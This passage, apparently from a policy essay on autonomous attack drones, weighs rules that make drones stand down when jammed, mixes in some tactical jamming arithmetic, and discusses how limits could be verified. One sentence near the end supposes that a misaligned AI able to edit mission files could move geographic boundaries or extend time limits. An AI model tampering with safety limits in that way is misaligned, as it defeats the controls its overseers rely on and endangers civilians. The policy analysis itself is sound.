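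An army at war would object that if jamming makes a drone stand down, the enemy will jam everywhere and create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that giving the drone full permission on bad evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission" without defeating the jamming. He would also let the drone keep any abilities the jamming has not affected. It could keep navigating, watching a target or flying to a safe area, and might still attack some types of target if several onboard sensors agreed.

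The reply works well when jamming degrades the drone's information. A drone that has lost its position should not attack a target on the assumption that it is inside an approved area. The reply works less well when jamming cuts only the link. The drone's camera may still have a clear view of a tank, and its identification is no less accurate without the link, but the owner can no longer correct it. If the drone attacks anyway because its own sensors agree, jamming creates no sanctuary, but the owner cannot abort the attack. Standing down gives the owner some protection against mistakes but lets the enemy create a sanctuary by jamming.

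Slow recovery also makes that sanctuary easier to maintain, a drawback Oktenli does not consider. Suppose a drone needs the link to attack and regains permission only after 30 seconds without jamming. A jammer that transmits for one second in every 30 could keep the drone standing down indefinitely, using about 3% of the energy of constant jamming. In principle, one transmitter could cover 30 frequency bands in turn. This would help defenders who cannot jam around the clock. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so a brief interruption within the last 500 metres would end the attack unless the drone could circle and try again.

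The objection is right about the front line, where armies bought autonomous drones to get past jammers and will not readily program them to abandon an attack when they lose contact. It is much weaker elsewhere. Combining the two proposals would help, by using Carey's map to decide where Oktenli's rule requires a link. A drone that lost contact could finish its attack in an empty stretch of enemy-held ground, but would have to stand down over a town or near a neutral country's border. The enemy would then gain a sanctuary mainly in towns, which would give it a reason to park its trucks among civilians. The law of war already requires armies to keep military targets away from populated areas as far as they can, but the combined rule would give them more to gain by ignoring that duty.

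### Can anyone check?

Limits on mines are fairly easy to verify because an inspector can test a sample. If 29 mines in a row destroy themselves on time, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the batch would fail. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would still work after 120 days, the inspector would need about 3,000 successes in a row, which is expensive but possible.

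One software test can in principle cover every drone that runs the same version, but the result no longer applies after the next update. An inspector would have to confirm that the files on drones at the front match the tested ones. Governments show little interest in allowing such checks. The December 2025 draft only encouraged states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. Turkey said in September that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

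The enemy may be best placed to check what limits are programmed into a drone. Ukrainian investigators say they read the target list on a Molniya's computer, so they could presumably also have read a boundary or a time limit if there was one. This works only while the files are left unencrypted, and finding a limit in one drone does not show whether drones launched the next day have it.

Anyone who can alter a mission file before launch, including a misaligned AI, can also move the boundary or extend the time limit. A separate timer that cuts power to the fuse, and that the flight computer cannot reset, would still work after such tampering. It would disarm a seized drone at the same moment as a stray one, and inspectors could test it as they test mines. But it would protect nobody until it ran out, and a drone with a five-hour mission would need a timer set for more than five hours.
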